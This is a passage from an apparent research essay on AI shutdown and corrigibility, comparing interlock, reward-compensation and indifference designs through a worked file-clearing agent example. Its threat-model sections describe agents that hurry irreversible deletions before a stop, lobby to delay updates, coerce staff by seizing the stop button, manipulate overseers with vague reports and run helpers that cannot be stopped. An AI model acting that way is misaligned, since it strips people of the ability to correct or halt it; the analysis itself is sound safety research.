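Hudson then makes the agent myopic, so that it cares only about its reward for the present step. This would not be enough if the reward were simply the long-run value of each action under the original goal, because whatever that goal favored would still score highest. An agent without the option to refuse would get 8.86 for starting the careful job and 10 for quick deletion, and it would still hurry. An agent with the option would still refuse. The transformed reward is instead

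R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a_0) if i = 0

where Q(s, a_0) is the expected total reward under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them. With δ = 1 and no discounting, the file-clearing agent faces these rewards:

| Action | Original goal, hazard of 10% | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the careful job, refuse a stop | 15 | 15 |
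| Start the careful job, accept a stop | 13.50 | 16 |
| Delete at once, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Delete at once, accept a stop | 10 | 11 |

The 13.50 figure assumes that an agent with the original goal accepts a stop only in this step and refuses all later ones. Under the transformed goal, the agent starts the careful job and lets people stop it. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so a stop can't reduce that reward. The agent is patient even though it is as short-sighted as possible, because the prediction already includes the later reward. Holtman's short-horizon agent hurries because its plan leaves out that later reward.

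Hudson's definition of *corrigible* is strict enough to rule out time pressure. A goal is corrigible if the set of best actions would be the same if the agent were guaranteed to keep its goal whenever an update arrived. An ordinary planner at a hazard of 10% fails this test even if it never touches the button, because it deletes at once but would do the careful job if nobody could stop it. Theorem 3.1 states that the transformation makes a goal corrigible if the goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on the goal itself. The theorem also states that, until an update signal arrives, the transformed agent earns as much under the original goal as the original agent would, provided that each action has the same consequences whichever of the two goals the agent has.

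The design has the main advantage of exact compensation, which is that the stop hazard doesn't affect the agent's choice, and it doesn't require a compensating reward at the moment of the stop. An error in the prediction can't make refusing look better than accepting, because the same prediction enters both rewards, but it can make quick deletion look better than careful work. If the predictor learns mostly from runs in which the agent accepted stops, its estimate for the careful job may be nearer to 8.86 than to 15, and the agent would hurry again. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so loses the agent no reward, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel loses it at least a little.

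Hudson argues that earlier compensation schemes, including Holtman's, work only if the model leaves out the agent or its shutdown signals. This doesn't quite fit Holtman's car-factory paper, where the reward function is part of the world. But the first proof in that paper does require that nothing else in the world can respond to which reward function the agent has, and virtual self-sabotage can arise when something does. Holtman's revised correction drops this requirement.

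## What can bring the time pressure back?

In the planning world of Holtman's interlock agent, pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent, but everything else that could end its work remains. The company's staff could cut the power to the servers, disconnect them from the network, remove the disks, or get a court to forbid the deletion. An accurate learned model, L, predicts these events and their effects on the files, so the agent plans around them as an ordinary planner would. Holtman writes about agents that resist being stopped, so applying his points to agents that hurry to act before a stop is an inference.

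### Stops that remain in the plan

Only a stop that works through the agent's mode drops out of the plan.

| How people stop the agent | What the agent expects in its planning world | Can it cause haste? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press the stop button | It carries on working | no |
| Cut the power to the servers | Its delete commands reach machines that are off | yes |
| Disconnect the servers from the network | Its commands don't arrive | yes |
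| Take away the disks | There is nothing left to clear | yes |
| Get a court order | It depends on how the company carries out the order | sometimes |
| Unplug the agent's own computer | It depends on whether L includes that computer | sometimes |

In his car-factory paper, Holtman suggests reading the button press as the passing of a law that bans petrol car sales. If a law reaches the agent only as a button press, it affects the plan no more than the button does. But a law that makes the company revoke the agent's passwords would still count as a stop.

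The agent's own computer is a less clear case. Holtman calls it a "Platonic entity" in his models because it lies outside the changing world, where nothing can damage it, although a real computer fails when it loses power. If L leaves the computer out, the agent expects to keep working after somebody unplugs it. But L may include facts about the hardware that the agent has learned by observation or from its own design documents, and the agent might then expect its work to end when it loses power.

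Several small risks of being stopped can together bring the time pressure back. Suppose there are four uncovered ways to stop the agent, each with a 2% chance per step. The careful job is then worth 15 × 0.98^20 = 10.01, so the agent still chooses it, but only narrowly. A fifth such way would lower the value to 9.05, and the agent would delete the files immediately.

### People with a dead button

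The people in the planning world are models that the agent's learning system has built. Holtman expects that even an agent with no more than human ability may model people accurately enough to create complicated dynamics. His example is the input-terminal agent, whose reward function people can update while it runs. The terminal doesn't work in the agent's planning world, where people end up physically attacking the agent.

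The staff in the file-clearing agent's planning world have the same problem. When they press the button and the agent carries on, they look for another way to stop it. Suppose they press with probability 0.10 per step and, when the agent ignores them, cut the power to the servers with probability 0.8 before it can act again. The hazard in the plan is then 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 per step, so the careful job is worth 15 × 0.92^5 = 9.89 and the agent hurries. If the probability of cutting the power is 0.7, the hazard is 0.07, the careful job is worth 10.44, and the agent waits. The agent switches from waiting to hurrying when that probability reaches about 0.78.

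The real button works, so the real staff would have no need to cut the power. The agent hurries because it plans for a power cut that would happen only if it ignored the staff. The proof that a button press doesn't affect the agent's plan assumed that a press affects nothing else in the agent's surroundings, but here it affects what people do next. Breaking the causal chain earlier would keep the agent from planning around a dead button, but the agent would then expect the staff to tolerate its mistakes.

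Reward compensation doesn't solve this problem if designers calculate it with Holtman's correction, which gives the agent the value it would get in an imagined future where it ignores the stop signal. The staff cut the power in that future too, so the compensation is too small and the careful job is again worth 9.89.

The timing of the reaction also matters. Suppose the staff need a full step to reach the circuit breaker. The agent can plan to check the list carefully and delete everything only if it sees the button go down. This plan earns 15 if nobody presses the button and at least 10 if somebody does, so its expected value is at least 15 × 0.59 + 10 × 0.41 = 12.95, and the agent starts checking. A real press halts the agent before it can carry out the planned deletion, but the deletion would happen if the real button were broken.

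### The attack on the car factory

Holtman simulated a reaction of this kind in 2020 with a version of his car factory where people, instead of pressing a button, upload a reward function that penalizes petrol cars. The agent receives compensation for the change but can still lobby to delay it, and its lobbying power again determines how many steps of delay each attempt gains.

The 2020 version adds a second decision. If the agent keeps building petrol cars after the update, people try the terminal again, conclude that something has broken and attack the factory. Their attack permanently disables the machinery for petrol cars but leaves the machinery for electric cars intact. The attack normally comes after three steps of unwanted petrol production, but the agent can lobby to delay it too.

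The attack occurs only in the virtual future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, where the agent ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. Nobody attacks in the real part of any run, because there the agent switches to electric cars as soon as people update its reward function.

| Lobbying power | What the agent really does | What happens in the virtual future |
| --- | --- | --- |
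| 0 | does not lobby | people attack after three steps |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | does not lobby | the agent lobbies and delays the attack a little |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | lobbies to delay the update | the agent lobbies to delay the attack |
| 1 and 2 | does not lobby | the agent puts off the attack until the end of the run |
| 5 | does not lobby | the attack never comes |

The rewards explain most of this pattern. Under the old reward function, ten petrol cars earn 20 per step and ten electric cars earn 10, so delaying the attack by one step gains 10 before discounting. Each lobbying action gives up one petrol car, which loses 2. At a power of 0.2, the action gains at most 2 before discounting, and less than it loses after. At 0.4 it gains up to 4, so lobbying can be worthwhile. Once the power reaches 1, the agent in the virtual future can keep delaying the attack on its own, and a later update gains it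 too little to make up for the reward lost by lobbying.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But at intermediate levels of power the agent still lobbies, even though his safety proofs hold in this toy world. He is unsure whether designers can ever fully suppress the remaining incentive in real life.

The simulated agent delays a decision rather than rushing, and it has no quick, irreversible way to collect its reward in the factory. Still, the result shows that an attack that never happens can change what a compensated agent does. In the file-clearing example, the imagined power cut gives the agent a reason to hurry rather than to lobby.

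### A race to the button

Holtman also describes an agent that tries to control the stop button even though pressing it can't stop the agent in its planning world. The agent is rewarded for making paperclips and considers threatening to kill everybody who refuses to help. If L models people's minds correctly, the agent will find that such threats work better when it first blocks access to the button, presumably because people who think they can still switch the agent off are less likely to give in.

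He advises overseers, both human and automated, to watch for this move and press the real button before the agent can block it. If the overseers always press it in time in the planning world, the agent has no incentive to try. If the agent finds a plan with a good chance of blocking the button first, that plan may be the best one available. If the plan's expected reward exceeds the utility ceiling, the interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step, but otherwise the agent has become unsafe.

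Suppose the file-clearing agent could earn 40 by coercing the staff if it reached the button first, and nothing if it lost the race. It would try whenever its chance of winning was above 37.5%, because the plan's expected value would then be higher than the 15 it could earn by doing the job carefully. A ceiling of 20 would stop it in advance only if the chance was above 50%, so the agent would still start the race if the chance was between 37.5% and 50%. A ceiling of 16 would narrow that range to between 37.5% and 40%, but it would also halt an agent that had found an honest way to earn 17.

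The interlock checks the ceiling at every step, so it would also halt an agent that had won the race and now expected 40, but by then the agent would control the button. Overseers are more likely to prevent the attempt if the agent knows how fast they are. If it underestimates their speed, they won't deter it from starting the race, though they may still win.

This is time pressure too, since the agent has to act before the overseers notice. Lowering the reward would weaken that pressure. Holtman proposes capping the reward the agent can earn in each step, to make tampering with sensors less attractive. If a similar cap held the file-clearing agent's total to 15, even coercion that was certain to succeed would be worth no more than the careful job. Designers would have to raise the cap as the agent got better at honest work, and Holtman suggests an input terminal for such changes.

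### What the record cannot show

A real press halts the interlock agent, so L has no examples to use when predicting what the agent could still do after one. Holtman raises this kind of difficulty for a different design, an AI system that answers questions about the future. That system plans in a world where people always see a blank screen, which never occurs naturally in its record. The claims that the stop button creates a similar gap and that this gap can cause haste are inferences from his account.

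He describes predictors that fit the record perfectly but whose predictions don't depend on which action the agent chooses. One is a giant lookup table of past events. Another contains a model of the agent's computer and uses the actions that this modeled computer would take, whatever the plan prescribes. If the modeled computer includes the interlock, it halts after a press, so the agent's planning accounts for the stop again. At a hazard of 10%, the careful job is again worth 8.86, and the agent hurries.

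Holtman relies on a preference for simpler predictors, helped by random exploration, to rule out both in most cases. But a stopped agent doesn't explore, so it never gathers examples of itself working after a stop-button press.

An error in L that is harmless alone can bring the time pressure back when combined with people's reactions. Suppose L wrongly predicts a 50% chance that the agent's commands have no effect after a press. This lowers the careful job's value to 11.61, and the agent waits. If L instead predicts, without that error, that staff will cut the power after 60% of ignored presses, the value is 11.01, and the agent also waits. With both, the job survives an ignored press only 20% of the time, so the hazard is 8%. The careful job is then worth 9.89, and the agent deletes the files.

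Mistakes about events after a press are also hard to correct. Holtman imagines a learning system that has no record of a robot with pink polka dots entering the building that houses the agent's computer. The system wrongly predicts that the alarm has only a 0.027% chance per step of detecting the robot. When the robot enters, the alarm goes off and gives the system a correcting example, although the system learns too slowly to prevent a disaster. A mistaken prediction about working after a press never gets a correcting example, because each real press halts the agent.

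A common precaution could increase the pressure to hurry. Holtman recommends that an agent with an imperfect model assign less value to plans with uncertain outcomes, because it would otherwise exploit errors in the weak parts of the model. The careful job has a 41% chance of running into a press, after which L is at its weakest, while quick deletion has no such risk. If the agent discounted the reward in those cases by more than about 81%, it would hurry. Holtman notes that penalizing uncertainty also gives the agent an incentive to pressure people to be more predictable. The incentive wouldn't cover their use of the input terminal, but it would cover anything else they did that could affect the agent, such as cutting the power.

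Designers could begin the record with simulated runs in which the agent keeps working after someone presses the stop button. Those runs would show what a delete command does, but the simulated staff would react only as the designers had imagined. An earlier design for the question-answering system gets real examples by occasionally hiding an answer at random. Doing the same here would mean deliberately making the stop button fail sometimes. That would improve the predictions, but a less reliable stop button is a serious drawback.

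### Counting more events as a press

One remedy is to make other ways of stopping the agent work through the button. Holtman describes a button that depends on signed messages from a remote operations center. The agent may continue working normally only while the messages keep arriving. People press the button by telling the center to stop sending them, and a lost connection also counts as a press. Holtman wanted the button to be hard to disable, since the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key. In an interlock agent, the same arrangement would also keep some kinds of network isolation out of the plan.

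Counterfactual planning works only if the disconnection doesn't also block the job. If the agent runs beside the servers and the staff cut the outside line, it can still clear files in its planning world. But if they cut the line between the agent and the servers, its commands don't arrive, whatever mode it is in. Compensation has the same limit. Holtman's correction calculates the lost reward from the situation when the button is pressed, so if the line to the servers is already down for good, the calculated loss is zero.

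Handling power cuts requires hardware as well as a new trigger. Holtman would give the agent's computer, and the sensors and actuators that matter for safety, a back-up supply that lasts long enough for a safe shutdown. In the file-clearing example, designers could also connect the servers to the back-up and set the agent's mode to stop whenever the power is cut. If the back-up lasted five steps, the agent in the planning world could finish the careful job after any cut, so it would no longer have a reason to hurry because of one. The real agent would halt at once. The planning agent would still face the risk that staff would disable the back-up as well.

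Every extra trigger also causes some false alarms. If the connection to the operations center fails in 1% of steps, the company needlessly loses about 5% of its careful jobs. And designers can only cover the kinds of stop they have thought of.

### Editing the planning world

If designers can read the agent's model, they can change it before the agent plans. Holtman considers a model that begins with a list of physical objects, each with an estimated position and motion. A program could add to this list a strong barrier around the agent's computer, which would save the company the cost of a real one. It could also give the people in the planning world weapons or allies that they don't have, so that the agent would be less willing to start a fight. Or it could remove weapons that people do have. The agent would then be unprepared for them, and people would be more likely to win a real fight.

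Holtman warns, based on the car-factory simulation, that making the modeled people stronger may make the input-terminal agent more dangerous. In that agent's planning world, people attack it because their terminal doesn't work. The more damage they can do, the more the agent can gain by delaying the update that leads to the attack.

The same effect can make the file-clearing agent hasty. Suppose the modeled staff cut the power after 70% of ignored presses, so the agent waits. Designers who worry about coercion then add a second circuit breaker to the planning world, which raises the share to 80%, and the agent deletes the files at once. Removing all the breakers would have made the agent more patient, because the careful job would have been worth 15, but it could also have made the agent more willing to fight the staff, because coercion would have been more likely to work.

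Editing also requires a model that people can read, and many learned models are close to black boxes. Even if the model is readable, the program changes only the situation at the start of the plan. If L predicts that staff without a breaker will call an electrician, the time pressure returns a few steps later.

### More safeguards, more ways to be stopped

Holtman doesn't think any technique can provably reduce the remaining risks to zero in a complex environment. He recommends several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, because they are unlikely to all fail at once.

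Extra safeguards can bring the time pressure back if they can end the job. Suppose the company adds three independent cut-off switches to the servers, each with a 3% chance per step of ending the job. With only one switch, the careful job would be worth 12.88 and the agent would wait, but with all three it is worth 9.50 and the agent hurries. Because the switches are independent of the agent's software, they are useful when that software fails, but the agent also still accounts for them when it plans. Requiring a person's approval to delete files adds protection without making the job more likely to be stopped.

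Overseers could also check in advance whether the agent is likely to rush. Holtman suggests monitoring the planning world for the probability that something will enter the protected zone around the agent's computer, and raising an alarm or stopping the agent if it gets too high. If the model is readable, overseers could add up the chances of a power cut or disconnection in the same way. In the file-clearing example, they should worry if the total chance of such a stop during the careful job exceeds one third, because the agent will then prefer quick deletion.

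They would also need a margin for error. Holtman compares the problem to bridge building, where engineers may divide the strength of the steel by a safety factor of 3. Applying the same factor to the break-even hazard of 7.8% would limit the uncovered hazard to about 2.6% per step, and the careful job would then be worth 13.15. But the hazard is harder to estimate than the strength of steel, because it depends on what the staff would do if the agent ignored them, and nobody can observe that while the button works. Holtman also expects the feedback between people and a learning agent to be especially hard to simulate.

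## What does an agent fail to do when it does not expect a stop?

An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to hurry before a stop, but also no reason to prepare for one. It may pass through states in which a stop would do great harm, and may start helper programs that nobody can switch off. How cautious it is depends entirely on its reward function.

### Patience without caution

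Suppose the careful way of clearing the old files gives a reward of 9 instead of 15, while deleting them at once gives 10. Holtman's interlock agent, whose planning world has no working stop, chooses the higher reward and deletes the files at once, including the payroll records on the list. An agent that gets exact compensation for a stop does the same. Neither agent is under time pressure, because both would make this choice even if the company had never installed a stop button.

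In the original example, the agent waited because the careful job happened to have a higher reward. As a side effect, people had five steps in which they could check the list, but the agent got no reward for giving them that time.

Removing the time pressure makes it easier for designers to add caution. If the agent plans as if it won't be stopped, any penalty above 1 for deleting unchecked files makes it wait. With a 10% chance of being stopped at each step, a planner that models its own shutdown values the careful job at 9 × 0.9^5 = 5.31, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.69. Designers would also have to raise the penalty whenever people began to stop the agent more often.

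### A shortcut through an unsafe state

Now suppose the careful job is worth 15 again, but the agent has a second way of doing it. Halfway through, it can take apart the index that the servers use to find files, then rebuild it one step later. This shortcut makes the job worth 16. If the agent halts before it rebuilds the index, nobody at the company can open any files, which causes 50 units of harm.

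To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a 10% chance that people stop the agent at exactly that point, whichever method it uses, and no chance at any other time. Assume also that the reward function counts the harm, even though it comes after the agent has halted. A planner that models its own shutdown values the usual method at 0.9 × 15 = 13.50 and the shortcut at

0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 50 = 9.40

so it keeps to the usual method. It would take the shortcut only if the chance of a stop at that point were below 1/51, or about 2%. The interlock agent compares 16 with 15 and takes the shortcut whatever the chance is. At 10%, this costs the company 4.10 per job on average.

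An agent with exact compensation makes the same choice as the interlock agent. When people stop it with the index in pieces, its compensation is the 16 it could still have expected minus the −50 it will get after the stop, which comes to 66. Its total is 66 − 50 = 16, so the harm cancels out. If the reward function that applies after the stop ignores the harm, the harm never lowers the agent's reward, and the total is again 16.

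The result changes if the agent bears the harm but the compensation covers only the lost reward. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (16 − 50) = 11, compared with 15 for the usual method, so the agent avoids the shortcut and does not hurry. But it is no longer indifferent to the stop. It would give up as much as 1 to disable the button and take the shortcut safely. If the index were already in pieces, it would give up as much as 5 to rule out the 10% chance of a stop.

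| Agent | Usual method | Shortcut | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models its shutdown and counts the harm | 13.50 | 9.40 | usual method |
| Models its shutdown but does not count the harm | 13.50 | 14.40 | shortcut |
| Interlock agent | 15 | 16 | shortcut |
| Exact compensation | 15 | 16 | shortcut |
| Compensation for lost reward only, harm counted | 15 | 11 | usual method |

In a similar test, Holtman's car factory included a process that would destroy the machinery for electric cars at step ten. The agent could prevent this at step three by building one car fewer. The agent without compensation did so, because it expected to need the machinery once people had stopped petrol production. The compensated agent built the car instead. After the button press, it made electric cars for three steps and then stood idle because the machinery had broken.

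Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies for solar panels under the old policy until a new one takes effect, even if its staff know that the grants are failing. The blindness can also make an agent overspecialize and even dismantle equipment that its present goal doesn't require. The file-clearing agent might erase the spare copy of the index to free disk space, because it plans as if it will always be there to rebuild the original.

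### Doing nothing or shutting down in order

When the stop button is pressed, the basic interlock agent does nothing (the null action). That works well when the agent's actions are the problem, but when the index is in pieces, doing nothing causes the harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where switching it off directly may be dangerous. They think the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

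Holtman mentions a prepared shutdown policy as an alternative. Such a policy could spend one more step rebuilding the index and then halt. It would not bring back the time pressure, because the planning world still has no stop mode in which the agent would use the policy.

The agent also won't write the policy itself, because in its plan a better policy earns no extra reward. The designers have to write it before they know what state the agent will be in when somebody presses the button. A compensated agent instead plans its own shutdown by choosing the best actions under its post-press reward function. Arbital describes a similar design, in which designers supply a "suspend" utility function for the AI's behavior after the press. The compensated agent could deal with a broken index that nobody had anticipated. But it would still be planning after people had told it to stop, and its post-press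 reward function might contain its own mistakes.

Some damage is beyond any shutdown policy. It can't restore payroll records that the agent deleted before the press, and it can't run at all if the stop is a power cut. Even when it can run, it may fail. If it rebuilds the index with probability r, the shortcut benefits the company on average only if

0.9 > 0.1 × 50 × (1 − r)

which means that r must exceed 82%. The interlock agent takes the shortcut whether r is 99% or zero, because r does not appear in its plan. A long shutdown policy also carries a risk of its own. If the staff pressed the button because the agent was confusing one disk with another, an extra step of repairs could ruin a second disk.

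### Helpers without a stop button

Suppose the file-clearing agent can start a helper program that shares the work, which raises the value of the careful job to 18. Connecting the helper to the stop button lowers that value by 0.1. In the agent's planning world, the button stops nothing, so the agent compares 18 with 17.9 and leaves out the connection. At step three, the staff find the payroll records on the list and press the button. The agent halts, but the staff have no way to stop the helper, which finishes the job and deletes the records at step five.

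Holtman gives the same explanation for what he calls the sub-agent problem. An agent builds a sub-agent to score higher on its reward function, so it has no reason to add interlocks that wouldn't raise the score. His ceiling on expected reward helps somewhat, because the expected reward includes the sub-agents' contributions. A ceiling of 17 would stop the file-clearing agent before it started the helper. But if the expected reward passes the ceiling only after the helper is running, the interlock stops the main agent and not the helper. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency "still unsolved".

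An ordinary planner can have a stronger incentive to leave the helper unconnected. Suppose its reward counts files that the helper clears after the main agent has halted, and the helper can finish the job alone. At a hazard of 10% per step, the job is worth 18 with an unconnected helper and 17.9 × 0.59 = 10.57 with a connected one. This planner would give up as much as 7.43 in expected reward to keep the helper running after a press, whereas the interlock agent leaves out the connection only to save 0.1.

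Holtman tested this in the car factory by letting the agent build a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a sub-agent. One version of the line obeyed a stop signal from the main agent and the other ignored it, and both cost the same. The agent without compensation built the version with the stop function, because it expected to lose 20 per step if the line kept making petrol cars after the button press. The compensated agent was indifferent between the two.

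The stop function in this test worked only because the main agent passed the signal on to the helpers after the press. An agent that responds to the press with the null action would never send that signal. Its designers would have to include sending the signal in a shutdown policy or connect the helpers directly to the button.

### What counts as a good shutdown

Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown problem in which an AI system acts, a person asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the system then decides how to respond. Unlike Soares and colleagues, they include the person's own utility in the model, with zero as a neutral level. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

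- *Obedience:* The agent would be certain to shut down if the person asked it to.
- *Vigilance:* The person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect it to leave them better off.
- *Caution:* The person's expected utility is at least zero if the agent shuts down.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, the person asks for it and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. By the caution condition, shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

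Quick deletion can meet the first two conditions. The agent halts on request, and a person who leaves the button alone still counts as vigilant because a stop would make no difference by the time anyone could request it. Quick deletion fails the caution condition if the expected harm to the company from risking the payroll records exceeds the expected benefit of clearing the files, so checking for caution can reveal the harm from acting too quickly.

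The shortcut also violates the caution condition. Carey and Everitt include this condition because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never ask it to stop. They treat a long task as a series of shutdown problems, one for each step, and a shutdown at the step when the index is in pieces is worth −50. The unconnected helper violates the obedience condition, because an agent in their model has shut down only when all its sub-agents have too.

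They then examine *utility indifference*, their name for designs that compensate an agent for a shutdown request. In the version they analyze, which follows the 2015 design by Soares and colleagues, the agent makes its first decision as if no request could come. They prove that this agent is weakly shutdown instructable, which requires obedience only in situations that actually arise under its policy. The proof needs four assumptions:

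- Acting as if no request could come leaves the person vigilant.
- After acting in this way, the agent is still able to obey.
- Both a request and no request have some chance of happening.
- Shutting down is worth at least zero to the person under every policy.

The unconnected helper violates the second assumption of Carey and Everitt's proof, and the shortcut violates the last. The proof therefore assumes the preparation that both cases lack. Carey and Everitt warn that a utility-indifferent agent doesn't prepare for a shutdown request and may create sub-agents that won't stop. Their proof doesn't cover Holtman's later compensation formula, but his simulated agent had the same weakness.

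A design called *causal indifference*, which they credit to Jessica Taylor, does better on preparation. The agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N is the reward for normal work and R_S scores the shutdown. Because each term fixes the request by an intervention, the agent gains nothing by influencing it. The second term still gives the agent a reason to be ready to stop, so it avoids building helpers that won't. Carey and Everitt prove that it is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists and if indifference to the request is enough to ensure vigilance and caution.

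In their version, R_S penalizes only a failure to shut down. Suppose the designers also subtract the harm from a badly timed stop. The usual method then scores 15 + 0, quick deletion scores 10 + 0, and the shortcut scores 16 − 50 = −34, so the agent chooses the usual method. It can therefore prepare for a stop without hurrying, as long as R_S gives no credit for files cleared before the request. With that credit, quick deletion would score 20 and the usual method 15, so the agent would hurry. The design can also make the agent too cautious. Because the agent ignores how likely a request is, it would refuse the shortcut even if the chance of a stop were one in a thousand.

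Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants the system to shut down half of the time and says so reliably unless the system manipulates them. Manipulation raises the reward for normal work, so both kinds of agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever request the person makes. The person's expected utility is −1/4. The file-clearing agent would behave similarly if it saved effort by sending the staff a vague report that didn't name the payroll records. The report would make a press less likely, even though the agent wouldn't be trying to prevent one.

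Carey and Everitt suggest instead that the agent maximize its reward subject to all three conditions. This works if some policy can meet them. However, vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility, and designers who knew that could have the agent maximize it directly. For caution, Carey and Everitt point to existing methods that favor small or reversible effects without requiring full knowledge of what people value. A penalty on large or irreversible effects could also restrain the agent whose careful job yields a reward of only 9.

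### Can designers add preparation separately?

A defender of these designs could reply that hurry and resistance are worse failures than lack of preparation. If an agent resists, people can't correct its mistakes, and if it hurries, they may be too late. An unprepared agent at least stops when someone presses the button, and designers can handle the preparation in a separate layer. Holtman takes this approach, and he also sees a benefit in the agent not expecting a stop. A project team that leaves cancellation off its list of risks won't lobby management to keep the project alive.

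Holtman's layer for preparation adds a penalty to the reward function. In the car-factory version, the agent calculates how much an agent with only the post-press goal could earn from each state, and loses 10,000 if that amount is below 5. With this penalty, the compensated agent gave up one car to save the electric-car machinery, and it always built the assembly line with the stop function. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no new reason to lobby.

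The same idea would work for the shortcut. If the interlock agent's reward function penalized any state in which a stop would cause serious harm, the agent would do the job the usual way. If the designers then installed a shutdown policy that reliably rebuilt the index, they could remove the penalty and let the agent take the shortcut for the extra reward of 1.

But a preparation layer can itself make the agent hurry. Suppose the careful job moves files between disks in five steps, and a stop during any step would leave a mess that costs the company 12. At each step, the designers give the agent a penalty of 1.2, which is 12 times an assumed 10% chance of a stop. The penalties total 5 × 1.2 = 6 and lower the careful job's value to 9, so the agent deletes everything at once to avoid them. To prevent this, the designers would have to count the loss of unchecked files as harm too.

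The case where the careful job has a reward of 9 doesn't fit the defence's ranking of failures, because the agent deletes the files just as early as an agent under time pressure would. A penalty can prevent the early deletion, but an agent that expected a stop would need one too.

The defence is weakest for helpers. A helper that keeps deleting after the press does the same damage as a main agent that ignores the press. Holtman's penalty also misses some helpers. It worked on the second assembly line because the post-press goal penalises the agent for petrol cars. It would not apply to a line that built only petrol engines, because the goal counts only complete cars. None of the agents he tested would have had a reason to make that line stoppable.

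He considers penalizing every unstoppable sub-agent, but designers would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. One hard case he gives is a hobby club that the agent subsidizes, whose members build engines for the agent's cars because they enjoy it. After the stop button is pressed, the agent can end the subsidy, but it isn't clear that it may disband the club. He also suggests making components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. For the file-clearing agent, a discount of more than 0.1 on a connected helper would be enough.

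Holtman also expects that an advanced agent will usually try to keep some control over its helpers, because it can't predict with certainty which sub-goals it will pursue later. That would give the file-clearing agent a reason to build a helper that the agent can stop, but the staff need one that they can stop after the agent has halted.

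## What do experiments show about trained agents facing a stop?

Trained agents take bigger risks as a known deadline approaches, and many learn to resist a stop when doing so increases their reward. Some learning rules also make an agent behave as if no stop will come. These results come from different experiments, and none of them gave an agent the choice that the file-clearing agent faces, between quick work that nobody can undo and slower work that people can check. Evidence that agents resist a stop doesn't show that they rush to act before one, because an agent that expects to defeat its stop button has no need to hurry.

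### Risk-taking near a deadline

Reinforcement learning agents usually train in episodes, many of which end at a fixed time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied how that limit affects what an agent learns. They trained most of their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes a neural network more likely to choose actions that brought more reward than expected. Only some of the agents could see how many steps remained.

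In the Queue of Cars task, the agent drives a car stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward one slot, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward but a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. It earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit. The agent that could see the clock learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents without a clock learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

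In the last slot, the agent's best action depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking reaches the exit 80% of the time and waiting 50%. With two steps left, it should wait, because waiting first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%, assuming that the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it is.

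A deadline can also lead an agent to act late. In the Last Moment task, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but traps it and loses it 1 at every further step. An agent that can observe the time can learn to jump on the final step, because the episode ends before the first penalty. The file-clearing agent would do the same if deleting files without checking them earned 10 and brought a penalty of 20 one step later. It would do the job carefully if it expected no stop, but if it were certain to be stopped after step three, it would delete the files unchecked at step three to avoid the penalty.

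An agent trained with PPO learned a physical version of this trick while controlling Hopper, a simulated hopping robot rewarded for moving forward. Shortly before the end of a 300-step episode, the robot threw itself forward in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

The results show that ordinary training can make agents' behavior depend on the time left, without any instruction to hurry. But the deadline was part of the task, so the experiments didn't test how agents act when people might stop them or want time to check their work.

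A deadline still affects what an agent learns when the agent can't see the clock. To the agent, the end of an episode looks like a random event whose probability depends on its own behavior. If it stays in one state for all T steps, the episode appears to have a 1/T chance of ending in that state at each step. In a ten-step episode that chance is 10%, the same risk per step at which the file-clearing agent hurries.

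### Cutoffs that exist only in training

Designers often shorten episodes just to give an agent more varied experience, and want it to behave in deployment as though the work went on. Pardo and colleagues show how to keep these cutoffs from making it short-sighted. Many algorithms update their estimate of one state's value using their estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. If r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor and v(s′) the estimated value of the next state, the update should aim for

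r, if the task itself has ended

r + γ × v(s′), otherwise, including at a training cutoff

A common mistake is to use the first line at a cutoff, which assumes that no reward could have followed. The second line adds the estimated value of continuing, as reward compensation does when people stop an agent.

Pardo and colleagues put a prize of 50 in one corner of a small grid and a prize of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes ended after three steps. An agent that treated cutoffs as real endings always headed for the nearest prize, while one that bootstrapped at cutoffs learned to go for the larger prize.

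The agents preferred the quick prize because of how their update formula accounted for the cutoff. Away from the prizes, one visit in three ended in a cutoff, so the mistaken rule had the same effect as a one-in-three chance of being stopped on each visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, that rule values a cell next to the smaller prize at 19 and a cell four moves from the larger prize at about 12. Bootstrapping raises the second value to about 45.

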